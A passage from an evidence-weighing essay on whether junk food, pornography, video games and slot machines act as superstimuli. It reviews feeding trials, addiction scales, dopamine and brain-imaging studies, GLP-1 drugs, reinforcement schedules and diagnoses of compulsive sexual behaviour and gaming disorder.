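In a related explanation, Peter Rogers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, suggests that people learn to like foods that provide many calories without filling them up, which would have helped their ancestors build up fat when food was plentiful. The university's *New research finds that ultra-processed foods taste no better than less processed* describes his test, in which 224 adults looked at pictures of familiar foods and imagined eating them. They preferred foods with less fibre, a more intense taste, and similar amounts of energy from carbohydrate and fat. But on average they liked ultra-processed foods no more than other foods.

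Finlayson and colleagues asked 3,364 people about 436 foods, in surveys partly funded by the diet company Slimming World. The foods' nutrients explained about 20 percent of the variation in how much people liked them, and 40 to 60 percent of the variation in how likely people said they were to overeat them for pleasure. Whether a food was ultra-processed explained at most another 7 percent, and the balance of carbohydrate and fat added nothing. But because the analysis accounted for nutrients first, any appeal that manufacturers create by adding sugar and fat would count as an effect of nutrients, not of processing. Both studies also relied on ratings of pictures, which are a poor guide to how much people will eat.

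Processing weakens the link between sweetness and sugar, and artificial sweeteners make food sweet without sugar. In *Taste of Modern Diets*, sugar content explained 51 percent of the variation in sweetness among unprocessed foods but only 18 percent among ultra-processed ones.

### What happens when people eat freely?

Feeding trials give better evidence because researchers provide the food and, in the strictest trials, weigh what people leave. Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the first major trial in 2019. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for 28 days and ate an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed diet for two weeks each, in random order. The researchers matched the meals they served for calories, sugar, fibre, sodium, and the proportions of fat, carbohydrate and protein. Participants rated the two diets equally pleasant and could eat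 as much as they liked.

People in one trial ate about 500 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. Three later trials made similar comparisons. Hamano and colleagues (2024) studied overweight Japanese men, and Preston and colleagues (2025) studied young men in Copenhagen. Dicken and colleagues ran the longest trial, UPDATE, in England.

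| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Extra calories per day on ultra-processed diet | Effect on weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 | Gained 0.9 kg on ultra-processed diet, lost 0.9 kg on the other |
| Hamano | 9 | 1 week | 814 | Gained 1.1 kg more on ultra-processed diet |
| Preston | 43 | 3 weeks | No significant difference | Lost weight only on the unprocessed diet |
| Dicken and colleagues | 55 | 8 weeks | 327 (from food diaries) | Lost 1.05% on ultra-processed diet, 2.06% on the other |

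In UPDATE, both diets followed British healthy-eating guidelines, and couriers delivered the food to people's homes. The participants were overweight hospital staff, 50 of them women, who usually got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. They lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, probably because it was healthier than what they normally ate, but they lost about twice as much on the other diet.

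Cravings also fell more on the minimally processed diet, although people rated its flavours lower. But that diet was harder to stick to, since ten people dropped out while eating it and none did while eating the ultra-processed diet. "Bad" cholesterol (LDL) fell more on the ultra-processed diet, so the health results were mixed.

Rutigliani and colleagues argue that the effect in Hall's trial was temporary. People on the ultra-processed diet ate about 25 fewer calories each day than the day before, and if this had continued, the difference between the diets would have disappeared within another two weeks. But if the same trend continued for a month, people would eat less on the ultra-processed diet than on the other, so the trend is a poor basis for prediction. UPDATE found a difference in weight after eight weeks, but mostly in the first diet period, so how long the effect lasts remains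 uncertain.

*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of Hall's data, attributes part of the difference in intake to the unprocessed diet and argues that people have some "nutritional intelligence" in choosing what to eat. If whole foods help people eat less than usual, a gap between the two diets doesn't show that the ultra-processed one provoked an unusually strong response.

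### Why do people eat more?

Energy density, the calories in each gram of food, is one likely cause. Hall's team matched the diets' energy density with drinks included, but without drinks, the ultra-processed food had more calories per gram. The same was true of the ultra-processed diet in UPDATE. People judge a meal partly by its bulk, and *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* notes that they compensate poorly when researchers secretly change how many calories it contains.

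Eating faster makes this worse, because the calories a person takes in each minute equal the food's energy density multiplied by how fast they eat it. With invented numbers, someone eating 40 grams a minute of food with 1.2 calories per gram takes in 48 calories a minute, while someone eating 55 grams a minute of food with 1.8 calories per gram takes in 99. After ten minutes the second person has eaten 510 more calories, and fullness signals from the gut have had little time to take effect.

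In Forde, Heuven and colleagues' *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025), 41 Dutch adults spent two weeks on each of two diets, both about 95 percent ultra-processed. One diet had textures that people eat slowly, and the other had textures they eat quickly. The researchers matched the diets for portion size, calories per gram and how much people liked them. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and the difference did not shrink over the two weeks. Their weight did not differ between diets, but they lost 0.43 kilograms of body fat on the slow one. The slow diet also contained less fat (22 percent of calories, compared with 33), although the researchers did not attribute the result to this in their analysis.

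*Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* describes an experiment by Teo and colleagues in which texture changed how much people ate of both minimally processed and ultra-processed meals. Softness is common in factory food, but some less processed foods, such as mashed potato, are soft too.

Extreme palatability isn't needed to explain the overeating in these trials. Hall's participants ate more of one diet although they liked it no better than the other, and Forde's ate more of the diet they ate faster, although they liked both equally. Taste may still have contributed in UPDATE, where people preferred the flavours of the ultra-processed food. Signals from the gut are harder to rule out. Hall's team matched fat and carbohydrate across the diets as a whole, but one diet could still have contained more foods that combined the two.

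Eating speed and energy density don't fit the definition of a superstimulus well. Soft food speeds up a meal by reducing the effort of chewing, not by exaggerating a cue that human ancestors used to find good food. Sugar is a better example of an exaggerated cue, and the combination of fat and carbohydrate may be another. Junk food therefore contains superstimuli, but people would probably overeat it to some extent even if it tasted no better than their ancestors' food.

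### Can food be addictive?

Ashley Gearhardt and colleagues published the Yale Food Addiction Scale in 2009. A later version has 35 questions based on the 11 criteria that American psychiatrists use to diagnose a drug problem, with "certain foods" in place of the drug, according to *Meeting of Minds around Food Addiction*. A diagnosis also requires distress or impairment. *A randomized experiment of the effects of food advertisements* quotes an item from a shorter version: "I ate to the point where I felt physically ill."

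*Low carbohydrate and psychoeducational programs show promise* reports that about 14 percent of people in published studies worldwide meet the scale's criteria for food addiction. The foods they most often have trouble with are pizza, chocolate, potato chips, cookies and ice cream. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognizes food addiction as a disorder. The scale can count someone who meets only a few criteria, which for alcohol would mean a mild problem. Its questions are also borrowed from drug addiction, so what it measures is bound to resemble drug addiction to some degree. But the scale does measure one kind of harm, because someone who keeps eating until they feel ill, and is distressed by it, is acting against their own interests whatever the correct diagnosis.

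Davis (2014), in *Evolutionary and neuropsychological perspectives on addictive behaviors and addictive substances*, argues that nobody needs ultra-processed food, just as nobody needs nicotine. This is a reply to the common objection that people can't be addicted to something they need to live. Davis compares making such food to purifying drugs from plants, since both increase the potency of something that was once useful. On this view, candy is to an orange roughly what cocaine is to a coca leaf. If the analogy holds, junk food should have unusually strong effects on the brain.

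*Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested that prediction in 50 young, healthy adults with BMIs from 20 to 45. The researchers injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to D2 dopamine receptors. Dopamine released in the brain displaces some of the tracer, and a scanner can detect the loss. They scanned each person after an overnight fast and began a second scan 30 minutes after the person started drinking a vanilla milkshake high in fat and sugar. On average, the tracer's binding did not change, and people's responses were not reliably related to their body fat.

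Stimulant drugs reduce the tracer's binding by about 10 to 20 percent. The milkshake evidently released much less dopamine than these drugs do, which is good evidence against the popular claim that junk food affects the brain "like cocaine". But nicotine reduces binding by only about 5 percent, and some studies have failed to detect its effect. Since cigarettes are highly addictive, a food could also be addictive without causing a large dopamine surge.

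The scan was also unlikely to detect the brief dopamine bursts that signal prediction errors, because it measured binding over more than an hour and began after participants had finished the milkshake. Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), in *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, did find an increase after a similar milkshake, but in a pilot study of only 11 people. Darcey's participants had no history of addiction or disordered eating, so people with severe food cravings might respond differently. The participants whose dopamine appeared to rise found the milkshake more pleasant and wanted more of it. Those with stronger responses also tended to eat more cookies at a later buffet, though the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

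### Eating or inactivity?

Obesity might have increased because people move less, which would make food a smaller cause. The best way to measure how much energy people use in daily life is to have them drink water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only as water, while the oxygen leaves as water and carbon dioxide. The difference between the rates at which they leave shows how much carbon dioxide the body produces, and so how much energy it uses.

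In *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*, Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012) used this method with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The Hadza were more active than Western adults but used about as much energy per day, adjusted for body size. Their bodies may save energy on other functions when they move more.

In a much larger study, *Energy Expenditure and Obesity Across the Economic Spectrum* (2025), McGrosky, Pontzer and colleagues compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and city dwellers. People in richer populations were heavier and used more energy in total, but after adjustment for body size they used roughly 6 to 11 percent less than people in poorer ones. This difference accounted for only about a tenth of the extra obesity associated with economic development, which leaves diet as the most likely explanation for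 most of it. *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure* also reports that the energy people spend on activity has not declined as obesity has risen.

Junk food isn't necessarily the reason people eat more. In the 25 populations with suitable data, McGrosky and colleagues found more body fat where ultra-processed food made up a larger share of the diet. However, Rutigliani and colleagues point out that obesity in the United States rose from about 12 percent to almost 35 percent between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet stayed roughly stable. People could have eaten more of everything without changing that share, or manufacturers could have changed the ingredients in processed food. Comparisons between whole populations can't separate these possibilities from differences in income, portion size or price.

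### What do GLP-1 drugs show?

After a meal, the gut releases glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1), a hormone that helps control blood sugar and reduces appetite. It breaks down within minutes. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, activates the same receptors but lasts for days. It slows stomach emptying, especially early in treatment, and acts on brain areas that control hunger. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (2021), Wilding and colleagues reported that people taking semaglutide lost 14.9 percent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 percent for those on a placebo.

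Semaglutide also reduces people's desire to eat. Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity the drug for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. When offered as much food as they wanted, people ate about 24 percent less on semaglutide. They also reported less hunger, fewer cravings and better control over their eating. The drug didn't change what food was available, so the appeal of junk food must depend on the state of the body as well as on the food.

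Semaglutide's effect on appetite fits the view that overeating is a fault of appetite control rather than a superstimulus effect, but it doesn't establish it. A drug can suppress a strong response whatever caused it, just as a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. Within a year of stopping semaglutide, participants in a follow-up to Wilding's trial regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. Their appetite returned while they were living among the same foods.

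GLP-1 drugs may also reduce cravings for things other than food. Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder for nine weeks. Those taking semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less in a laboratory test, though they did not drink on fewer days. If larger trials confirm these results, they would suggest that the drug affects wanting more broadly, as well as making people feel full.

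### Regulation and lawsuits

Governments have begun to regulate ultra-processed food before agreeing on how to define it. The US health and agriculture departments asked for help in writing a uniform definition in July 2025, and Rutigliani and colleagues reported in June 2026 that several states were considering their own. California had already passed a law in October 2025 that defines ultra-processed food and will phase the products of most concern out of schools, starting in 2029. In January 2026, Britain banned advertisements for less healthy food on television before 9 p.m. and in paid online advertising at any time, using a score based on nutrients instead of processing. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a young man's suit against several manufacturers in August 2025 because he had not tied his diabetes to particular products. San Francisco sued ten companies that December,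 accusing them of designing and marketing food to be addictive. Rutigliani and colleagues warn that removing everything in the category could raise food costs, increase spoilage and take away fortified foods that some people rely on. Rules aimed at energy density, sugar or texture would avoid some of these problems, and the feeding trials support them better than they support a ban on processing itself.

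## Is pornography a superstimulus?

Sexual desire evolved to respond to signs that an attractive partner was nearby and willing. For most of human history those signs came from an actual person, whose interest usually took time and effort to win, but online pornography supplies them with no partner present.

*Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* calls internet pornography a supernormal stimulus and gives three reasons. Video is more arousing than other kinds of pornography or fantasy, new material is more arousing than familiar material, and people respond more to scenes they choose than to a collection someone else has chosen. Streaming sites offer all of this free at any hour.

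These reasons don't quite show that pornography is a superstimulus. A video is more lifelike than a photograph, but a lifelike imitation can still be weaker than the real thing. Novelty and choice are forms of abundance rather than exaggeration. The better argument for exaggeration is that producers select performers with unusual bodies and edit out anything dull. Pornography also separates sexual cues from their reproductive benefit, as contraception does.

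### The Coolidge effect

A male mammal that has mated until he loses interest will often start again if a new female appears. Biologists call this the Coolidge effect, after a joke about President Calvin Coolidge and a rooster. *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* lists rats, voles, cats, sheep and hamsters among the species that show it. The usual explanation is that a male can father more offspring by mating with several females than by mating repeatedly with one.

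Evidence from rats complicates that explanation. Sexually exhausted males that resume mating with a new female release no sperm, so they gain no offspring from it directly. They do dislodge the plug of semen left by an earlier male, which may reduce that male's chances of fathering offspring. In hamsters, the preference for a new female depends on smell, which pornography lacks. Not all animals show the effect. *No effect of mate novelty on sexual motivation in the freshwater snail* reports a test in one snail species that did not find it.

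The human evidence comes mostly from pictures and films. Men's arousal declines when they watch the same erotic film repeatedly and recovers when they see a new one. In 2015, Joseph and colleagues showed 21 men films of the same woman over several sessions, then a film of a different woman. The men ejaculated sooner and produced more semen with the new film. But these men had only grown used to a film, whereas the rats had mated to exhaustion. People also regain their appetite for dessert after a large dinner, so renewed interest in something new doesn't have to come from a special adaptation for finding new mates.

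The Coolidge effect became widely known through a 2012 TEDx talk by Gary Wilson, which has had more than 14 million views. Wilson argued that the "unending novelty" of pornography could be addictive and could spoil men's enjoyment of real relationships. *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0*, which takes its name from the talk, tested a small part of this argument and found that sexual arousal made familiar women less salient when heterosexual men judged attractiveness. This brief change in how men rate women does not show that they lose interest in a partner.

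### Is it stronger than the real thing?

Pictures can be rewarding even to animals that have no concept of pornography. Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005), in *Monkeys Pay Per View*, gave thirsty male macaques a choice of two squares to look at on a screen. Looking at either square earned the monkey fruit juice, but one also brought up a picture for less than a second. By varying the amounts of juice, the researchers worked out how much the monkey valued each kind of picture.

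The monkeys gave up juice to see females' hindquarters, but also to see the faces of high-status monkeys. They had to receive extra juice before they would look at low-status faces. The difference in value was about 10 percent of the usual juice reward. All four monkeys showed this pattern, though individual tastes vary. In *The use of preferred social stimuli as rewards for rhesus macaques*, other researchers measured how long four macaques looked at pictures. Only two preferred female hindquarters, while one preferred male faces and one looked longest at scrambled images.

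Deaner's experiment used ordinary photographs of females the monkeys already knew. It showed that an image can be a reward by itself, but not that an animal prefers an image to a mate, or an exaggerated image to an ordinary one.

A fair test of whether pornography is a stronger stimulus than real sex would offer people pornography and a willing, attractive partner, with both requiring the same time and effort. Nobody has run this test. Heavy use doesn't show that people prefer pornography, because it is free and immediately available and a partner is neither. Some indirect evidence comes from the International Sex Survey, led by the psychologist Beáta Bőthe. Among more than 50,000 respondents who had a partner, frequency of pornography use was practically unrelated to frequency of sex with that partner. If most people preferred pornography, those who used it more should have had less sex.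 However, people with a strong sex drive may do more of both, which could have hidden such an effect.

Some men seem to respond more strongly to pornography than to sex with women. Voon, Mole and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Sexual Cue Reactivity*, studied 19 men with compulsive sexual behaviour, 11 of whom reported low desire or erectile problems with women but not with pornography. The researchers selected these men because they had serious problems, so the figure is weak evidence about other users.

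AI image generators could make the exaggeration more extreme. In principle, a program could repeatedly alter a picture and keep the versions a viewer responded to most, as Ponce and colleagues did when they evolved pictures to activate single neurons in monkeys. Kampa, Krikova and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent appetitive memory in problematic pornography users*, suggest that AI-driven recommendations may already add to pornography's addictive potential, but they did not test this. None of the experiments described here used AI-generated pornography.

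### Inherited desire, learned cues

The claim about origin is easier to accept, since a sexually reproducing species could hardly have lasted without some inherited sexual response. But people also learn what to respond to. Kampa and colleagues put men in a brain scanner and showed them four geometric shapes. On most trials, one shape preceded pornographic pictures, another preceded pictures of money, and a third preceded scenes from video games. The fourth predicted none of these. The shape that predicted pornography became the most appealing, both to men with problematic pornography use and to men without it.

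A website or a laptop could become appealing in the same way, although neither resembles anything that aroused human ancestors. A particular genre of pornography may also gain its appeal this way. Sexual desire evolved, but a person's attraction to a given video may depend as much on what they have watched before as on evolved preferences.

### What brain scans can and cannot show

In Berlin, Simone Kühn and Jürgen Gallinat scanned the brains of 64 healthy men and asked how many hours a week they viewed pornography. Men who watched more had less grey matter in part of the striatum, a region involved in reward, and another part of the striatum responded less to sexual pictures. Kühn said in *Viewers of Pornography Have a Smaller Reward System*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, that the result could mean that regular use "dulls the reward system".

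It could also mean that men whose striatum was smaller to begin with find pornography more rewarding. Kühn and Gallinat acknowledged this but thought it less likely. A third factor, such as loneliness, might also affect both the brain and how much pornography a man watches. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a cross-sectional study, which measures each person once. They would need to scan people before and after their use changed, and preferably assign that change at random.

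Voon's team compared their 19 men with 19 others of similar age. The first group watched pornography for about 13 hours a week and the second for less than two. When both groups watched explicit videos, the men with compulsive behaviour reported more desire than the others but did not like the videos significantly more. They also had more activity in three brain regions, including the ventral striatum, that respond to drug cues in addicted people. Voon and colleagues linked this to the theory that addiction increases wanting without increasing liking.

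The split between wanting and liking was less clear than it sounds. The difference in liking for explicit videos fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.079), and a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 38 men. The compulsive group also liked the milder erotic videos more. The brain differences appeared only when the researchers restricted their analysis to regions they had chosen in advance.

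Prause, Steele and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of late positive potentials by sexual images in problem users*, found evidence against comparing pornography to drugs. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 55 people who had trouble controlling their use of sexual images and 67 who did not. The late positive potential is a brain wave that grows larger when a picture holds a person's attention. Cocaine users show a larger one when they see pictures of cocaine. In people with pornography problems, sexual pictures increased the wave less, relative to other pictures, than they did in the comparison group, especially among those with a strong desire for sex with a partner.

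Prause and colleagues suggested that their volunteers might have become used to such images or held back their responses. The volunteers may also have had milder problems than patients do. An ethics board had forbidden the researchers to recruit people in treatment, for fear of causing a relapse, and the problem group averaged only 3.8 hours of pornography a week.

A reply, *Decreased LPP for sexual images in problematic pornography users* (2016), argued that the weaker response might fit addiction, depending on the model. A sexual picture can be a cue that predicts a reward, like the sight of a pipe, or it can be the reward itself. Under the wanting theory, only the response to cues should grow. An experiment described in *Ventral Striatal Reactivity in Compulsive Sexual Behaviors* supports this distinction. Gola and colleagues showed 28 men with compulsive sexual behaviour and 24 men without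 it symbols that predicted either erotic pictures or money. The ventral striatum responded more strongly in the men with compulsive sexual behaviour to symbols that predicted erotic pictures, but not to the pictures themselves.

That is a reasonable reply to Prause, but it creates a problem for Voon's study, which used explicit videos and found a stronger response. If a larger response to pornography and a smaller one both count as signs of addiction, neither result can test whether pornography use is an addiction. Researchers need to decide before the experiment whether their images are cues or rewards.

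Kampa's experiment did separate the two. After the men had learned what each shape predicted, the researchers showed them the shapes without any pictures, and again about a week later. The 23 men with problematic use kept responding more strongly to the pornography shape than the other 35 men did, first in a brain region involved in attention and later in one involved in valuing rewards. The two groups' brain responses to the money and game shapes did not differ in these later phases. Kampa and colleagues conclude that problematic pornography use is a behavioural addiction, but they recruited fewer problematic users than planned, and the attention region was not in their original analysis plan. Persistent memories of pornography could also lead some men to develop problems, rather than result from using it.

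### Compulsion, addiction and guilt

The World Health Organization's manual of diseases, ICD-11, now includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. People with the disorder repeatedly fail to control their sexual urges, which causes them serious distress or damages their lives. They often continue the behaviour even when they get little or no satisfaction from it. According to *Evaluation and treatment of compulsive sexual behavior*, the organization classed it as an impulse control disorder rather than an addiction, after considerable debate. The DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, has no equivalent diagnosis.

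Frequent sex or masturbation is not enough for a diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines* cite a German study in which 12.1 percent of men had more than seven orgasms a week, once a common threshold for compulsive behaviour. In a later German study of the disorder itself, 4.9 percent of men and 3.0 percent of women had met the criteria at some point.

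The International Sex Survey screened 82,243 people in 42 countries and put 4.8 percent at high risk of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder (8.2 percent of men and 2.4 percent of women). Only 14 percent of the high-risk group had ever sought treatment. Many participants had volunteered after seeing advertisements on news sites, so they may not represent their countries. *Problematic pornography use across countries* reports that the same survey's estimates of problematic pornography use ranged from 3.2 to 16.6 percent, partly because different questionnaires gave different results. People who used pornography more often tended to score higher for compulsive sexual behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many people evidently use pornography often without losing control, while some who use it much less have problems.

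Some people feel addicted because they think pornography is wrong. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and colleagues found that religious users were more likely to consider themselves addicted, even though they did not use more pornography than others. Their moral disapproval largely accounted for the difference. Grubbs calls the conflict between a person's values and behaviour moral incongruence. *From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms* describes his model, in which moral incongruence and loss of control can each lead to distress.

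ICD-11's diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder excludes people whose distress comes entirely from moral judgement. Their distress is real, but it is weak evidence that pornography has overpowered their reward system, because people can feel terrible about something they do only occasionally. But someone who disapproves of pornography may also find their use hard to control.

### Does it harm the people who use it?

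The men in Voon's study describe harm that is hard to attribute to guilt alone. Sixteen of the 19 said pornography had damaged their relationships or social lives, and two had lost jobs for using it at work. But *The Pornography “Rebooting” Experience* concludes that most people who use pornography probably suffer no significant harm, although some do.

Evidence on sexual function is mixed. According to *Violent Content in Online Pornography Is Associated with Sexual Health*, studies of young men have linked erectile dysfunction to problematic pornography use, but not consistently to how often men watch. *Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* surveyed a large sample three times and compared each person's answers across the surveys. When pornography use increased, men's sexual functioning declined slightly and women's improved slightly. The partners of men who used more pornography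 were also less satisfied with their sex lives.

Following the same people over time rules out explanations based on fixed differences between them, such as upbringing, but sexual problems may still come before heavier pornography use. A man who starts having trouble with erections might avoid his partner and watch more pornography. If pornography harmed everyone by overstimulating the reward system, women should not have shown the opposite result. Perhaps men and women differ in how they use pornography or how they compare themselves with performers.

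If pornography causes these problems, giving it up should help. *The Pornography "Rebooting" Experience* analysed the journals that 104 men kept on an online forum while trying to abstain. Many reported benefits, but men who join such a forum already expect to benefit, and the study had no comparison group.

*Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms* is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned 176 students who regularly used pornography either to abstain for a week or to be free to continue. The students reported their cravings, moods and other symptoms every night. Overall, those who abstained showed no more signs of withdrawal than those who did not. An exploratory analysis did find more craving among abstainers who both scored high for problematic use and usually watched daily.

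The absence of withdrawal doesn't rule out addiction, as cocaine shows. A week is also too short to show whether relationships or sexual function would improve. Researchers would need to test that over months, in people who want to stop but can't.

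## Are video games and gambling machines superstimuli?

Video games combine several things that plausibly mattered to human ancestors: visible progress, mastery, status, cooperation, and rewards that arrive unpredictably. Unlike candy, they therefore have no single natural counterpart. A game can show progress every few seconds as points or a new level, whereas someone learning to throw a spear improved slowly and could hardly see the improvement. Ranked online games also give players an exact position among millions, while a hunter's standing depended on the opinions of a few dozen people.

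The quick, visible progress in video games looks like an exaggerated cue, but nobody seems to have tested whether people work harder for it than for equally quick and visible progress in a real skill. People were also devoted to chess and football long before computers. Unpredictable rewards are easier to study because gambling machines offer little else.

### Why unpredictable rewards keep people playing

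A fixed-ratio schedule gives a reward after a set number of responses, and a variable-ratio schedule varies that number around an average. Ferster and Skinner showed in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) that pigeons on a fixed ratio pause after each reward, while those on a variable ratio peck fast and steadily and keep pecking for a long time after the food stops.

If a gambling machine pays out on every tenth play, ten losses in a row prove that something has changed. If each play instead has a 1 in 10 chance of winning, a working machine produces ten straight losses 35 percent of the time and twenty straight losses 12 percent of the time. The chance of losing every play falls below 1 percent only after 44 plays.

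Persistence through repeated failure probably served hunters well. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones estimated in 1991 that Hadza men who hunted large animals made a kill on only about one day in thirty. A slot machine allows several hundred attempts an hour, so it offers unpredictable rewards far more often than hunting does.

Unpredictability also keeps each win surprising. Once a player has learned that the average return is 0.9 coins per play, a win produces a prediction error of 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 and a loss produces an error of −0.9. Over ten average plays, with one win and nine losses, these errors cancel out, so the machine's learned value stays at 0.9, unlike the value of the drug in Redish's model, which keeps rising. A player who learned equally from wins and losses would discover that each play costs more than it returns.

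If the player learned half as fast from losses as from wins, the learned value would instead settle at about 1.64 coins, and the machine would seem profitable. Anything that makes people learn less from losses could therefore keep them gambling.

### Near misses and losses presented as wins

Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. Someone who bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines and wins 30 cents on one of them has lost 70 cents, but the machine flashes and plays the sounds of a win. *Losses Disguised as Wins in Modern Multi-Line Video Slot Machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) reports that these disguised losses made novice players sweat about as much as real wins did, and more than ordinary losses did. In a later experiment, Dixon's group paired disguised losses with an unpleasant sound, and players became better at recognizing them as losses.

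In a near miss on a slot machine, two matching symbols line up and the third stops just short. A spear that lands beside an antelope shows that the thrower's aim is nearly right, so it makes sense to try again. A near miss on a slot machine has no bearing on the next spin, so the cue no longer carries the information that once made it useful. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) found that people rated near misses as less pleasant than other losses, yet had a stronger desire to continue after them if they had chosen the symbol themselves. This resembles wanting without liking. But the effect of near misses is less well established than that of losses disguised as wins. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) reviewed half a century of research, ran their own experiments, and found little evidence that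 near misses make people or pigeons play for longer.

### Gambling caused by a drug

Some treatments for Parkinson's disease provide the best causal evidence that dopamine affects gambling. The disease kills dopamine neurons, and drugs called dopamine agonists compensate by stimulating dopamine receptors directly. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* reports that patients taking agonists have higher rates of gambling disorder than patients on other treatments. The same drugs can also lead to compulsive shopping, eating and sexual behaviour. In a study of 3,090 patients, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found at least one of these four problems in 17 percent of those taking an agonist and 7 percent of the rest.

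Doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who might gamble more anyway, so this comparison doesn't establish cause. The timing is more convincing, because many patients start gambling heavily only after they begin the drug. Reducing the dose often relieves the problem, according to *Dopaminergic and Clinical Correlates of Pathological Gambling in Parkinson's Disease*, but not always. The patient in that report improved but was still gambling four hours a day three years later. People who take agonists for restless legs sometimes develop the same compulsions, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole cause.

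One possible explanation is that an agonist keeps stimulating the receptors when dopamine drops after a loss, so the patient learns less from losing. *By Carrot or by Stick* (Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, 2004) found that Parkinson's patients learned better from good outcomes when on medication and better from bad outcomes when off it. The same imbalance made the invented slot machine seem profitable. It doesn't follow that slot machines change healthy players' dopamine systems in a similar way, and most patients on agonists never develop a gambling problem.

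### The first scan of a video game player

In 1998, Koepp and colleagues published the first evidence of dopamine release during a video game. According to *Internet and Gaming Addiction*, eight men aged 36 to 46 steered a tank through a game for money during the type of scan later used in the milkshake studies. Tracer binding in the striatum was lower than at rest, a sign of dopamine release. *Molecular and Functional Imaging of Internet Addiction* adds that binding fell more in men who played better. *Internet and Gaming Addiction* likens the change to the effect of an amphetamine injection and concludes that gaming is biochemically comparable to drug use.

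That conclusion goes too far. The men were earning money, concentrating and moving a control, and the comparison with rest cannot show which of these released the dopamine. In *Changes in Striatal Dopamine Release Associated with Human Motor-Skill Acquisition*, tracer binding in part of the striatum was lower while people were first practising a movement than after they had learned it, although practising a movement is not usually addictive. *The effects of ecstasy on neurotransmitter systems* describes later scans of eight people with no history of ecstasy use. Their binding was 7 to 17 percent lower in four brain areas after a video game, but only one of the four changes was statistically significant. Games probably release dopamine, but the size of the effect and its connection with compulsive play are uncertain.

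### Reward or psychological needs?

In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006), the psychologists Richard Ryan and Andrew Przybylski, with Scott Rigby, argued that people enjoy games that satisfy three needs: autonomy (acting by choice), competence (being effective) and relatedness (connection with others). Their explanation does not rely on reward schedules. Players who felt these needs were met enjoyed a game more and were more interested in playing again.

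This account explains why people play difficult games that offer no prizes, which a schedule of rewards does not easily explain. The reward account better explains the appeal of slot machines, which require no skill and which many people play alone. The two accounts are partly compatible, because if humans evolved to seek competence, a game that gives a stronger sense of it than ordinary life does would be a superstimulus for that need, though not necessarily a harmful one.

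Players' reasons for playing seem to matter. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) found that players who enjoyed a game for its own sake more than usual reported slightly higher life satisfaction two weeks later. Feeling pressured to play was associated with slightly lower satisfaction, but that result was less certain.

### Gaming disorder

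The World Health Organization included gaming disorder in ICD-11 without setting a threshold for hours played. To be diagnosed, a person must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue or play more despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause marked distress or significantly impair the person's life, normally for at least 12 months.

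Estimates of how many people have gaming disorder vary with the questionnaire. *Global Prevalence of Gaming Disorder* (Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues, 2021) combined 53 studies and estimated about 3 percent, or 2 percent when counting only studies with better sampling. Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) used the criteria for "internet gaming disorder", which the American DSM lists as a condition for further study, and estimated that 0.3 to 1 percent of the general population might qualify.

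*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the dispute over diagnosing gaming disorder. Supporters of the diagnosis consider it a common behavioural addiction linked to isolation and low life satisfaction. Critics say that questionnaires exaggerate how many people have a serious problem, and that heavy play is often a way of coping with something else, such as depression. If so, treating only the gaming would leave the main problem in place. But people who play to cope could still lose control of their gaming, just as some people who drink to cope with depression become dependent on alcohol.

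Zendle and colleagues also cite interviews by Karhulahti and others with people who had gaming problems and with competitive players. Gaming interfered with the life that people with gaming problems wanted, while for competitive players it was part of the life they wanted. This difference matters more than how many hours someone plays when judging whether games hijack players.

### Does more play make people worse off?

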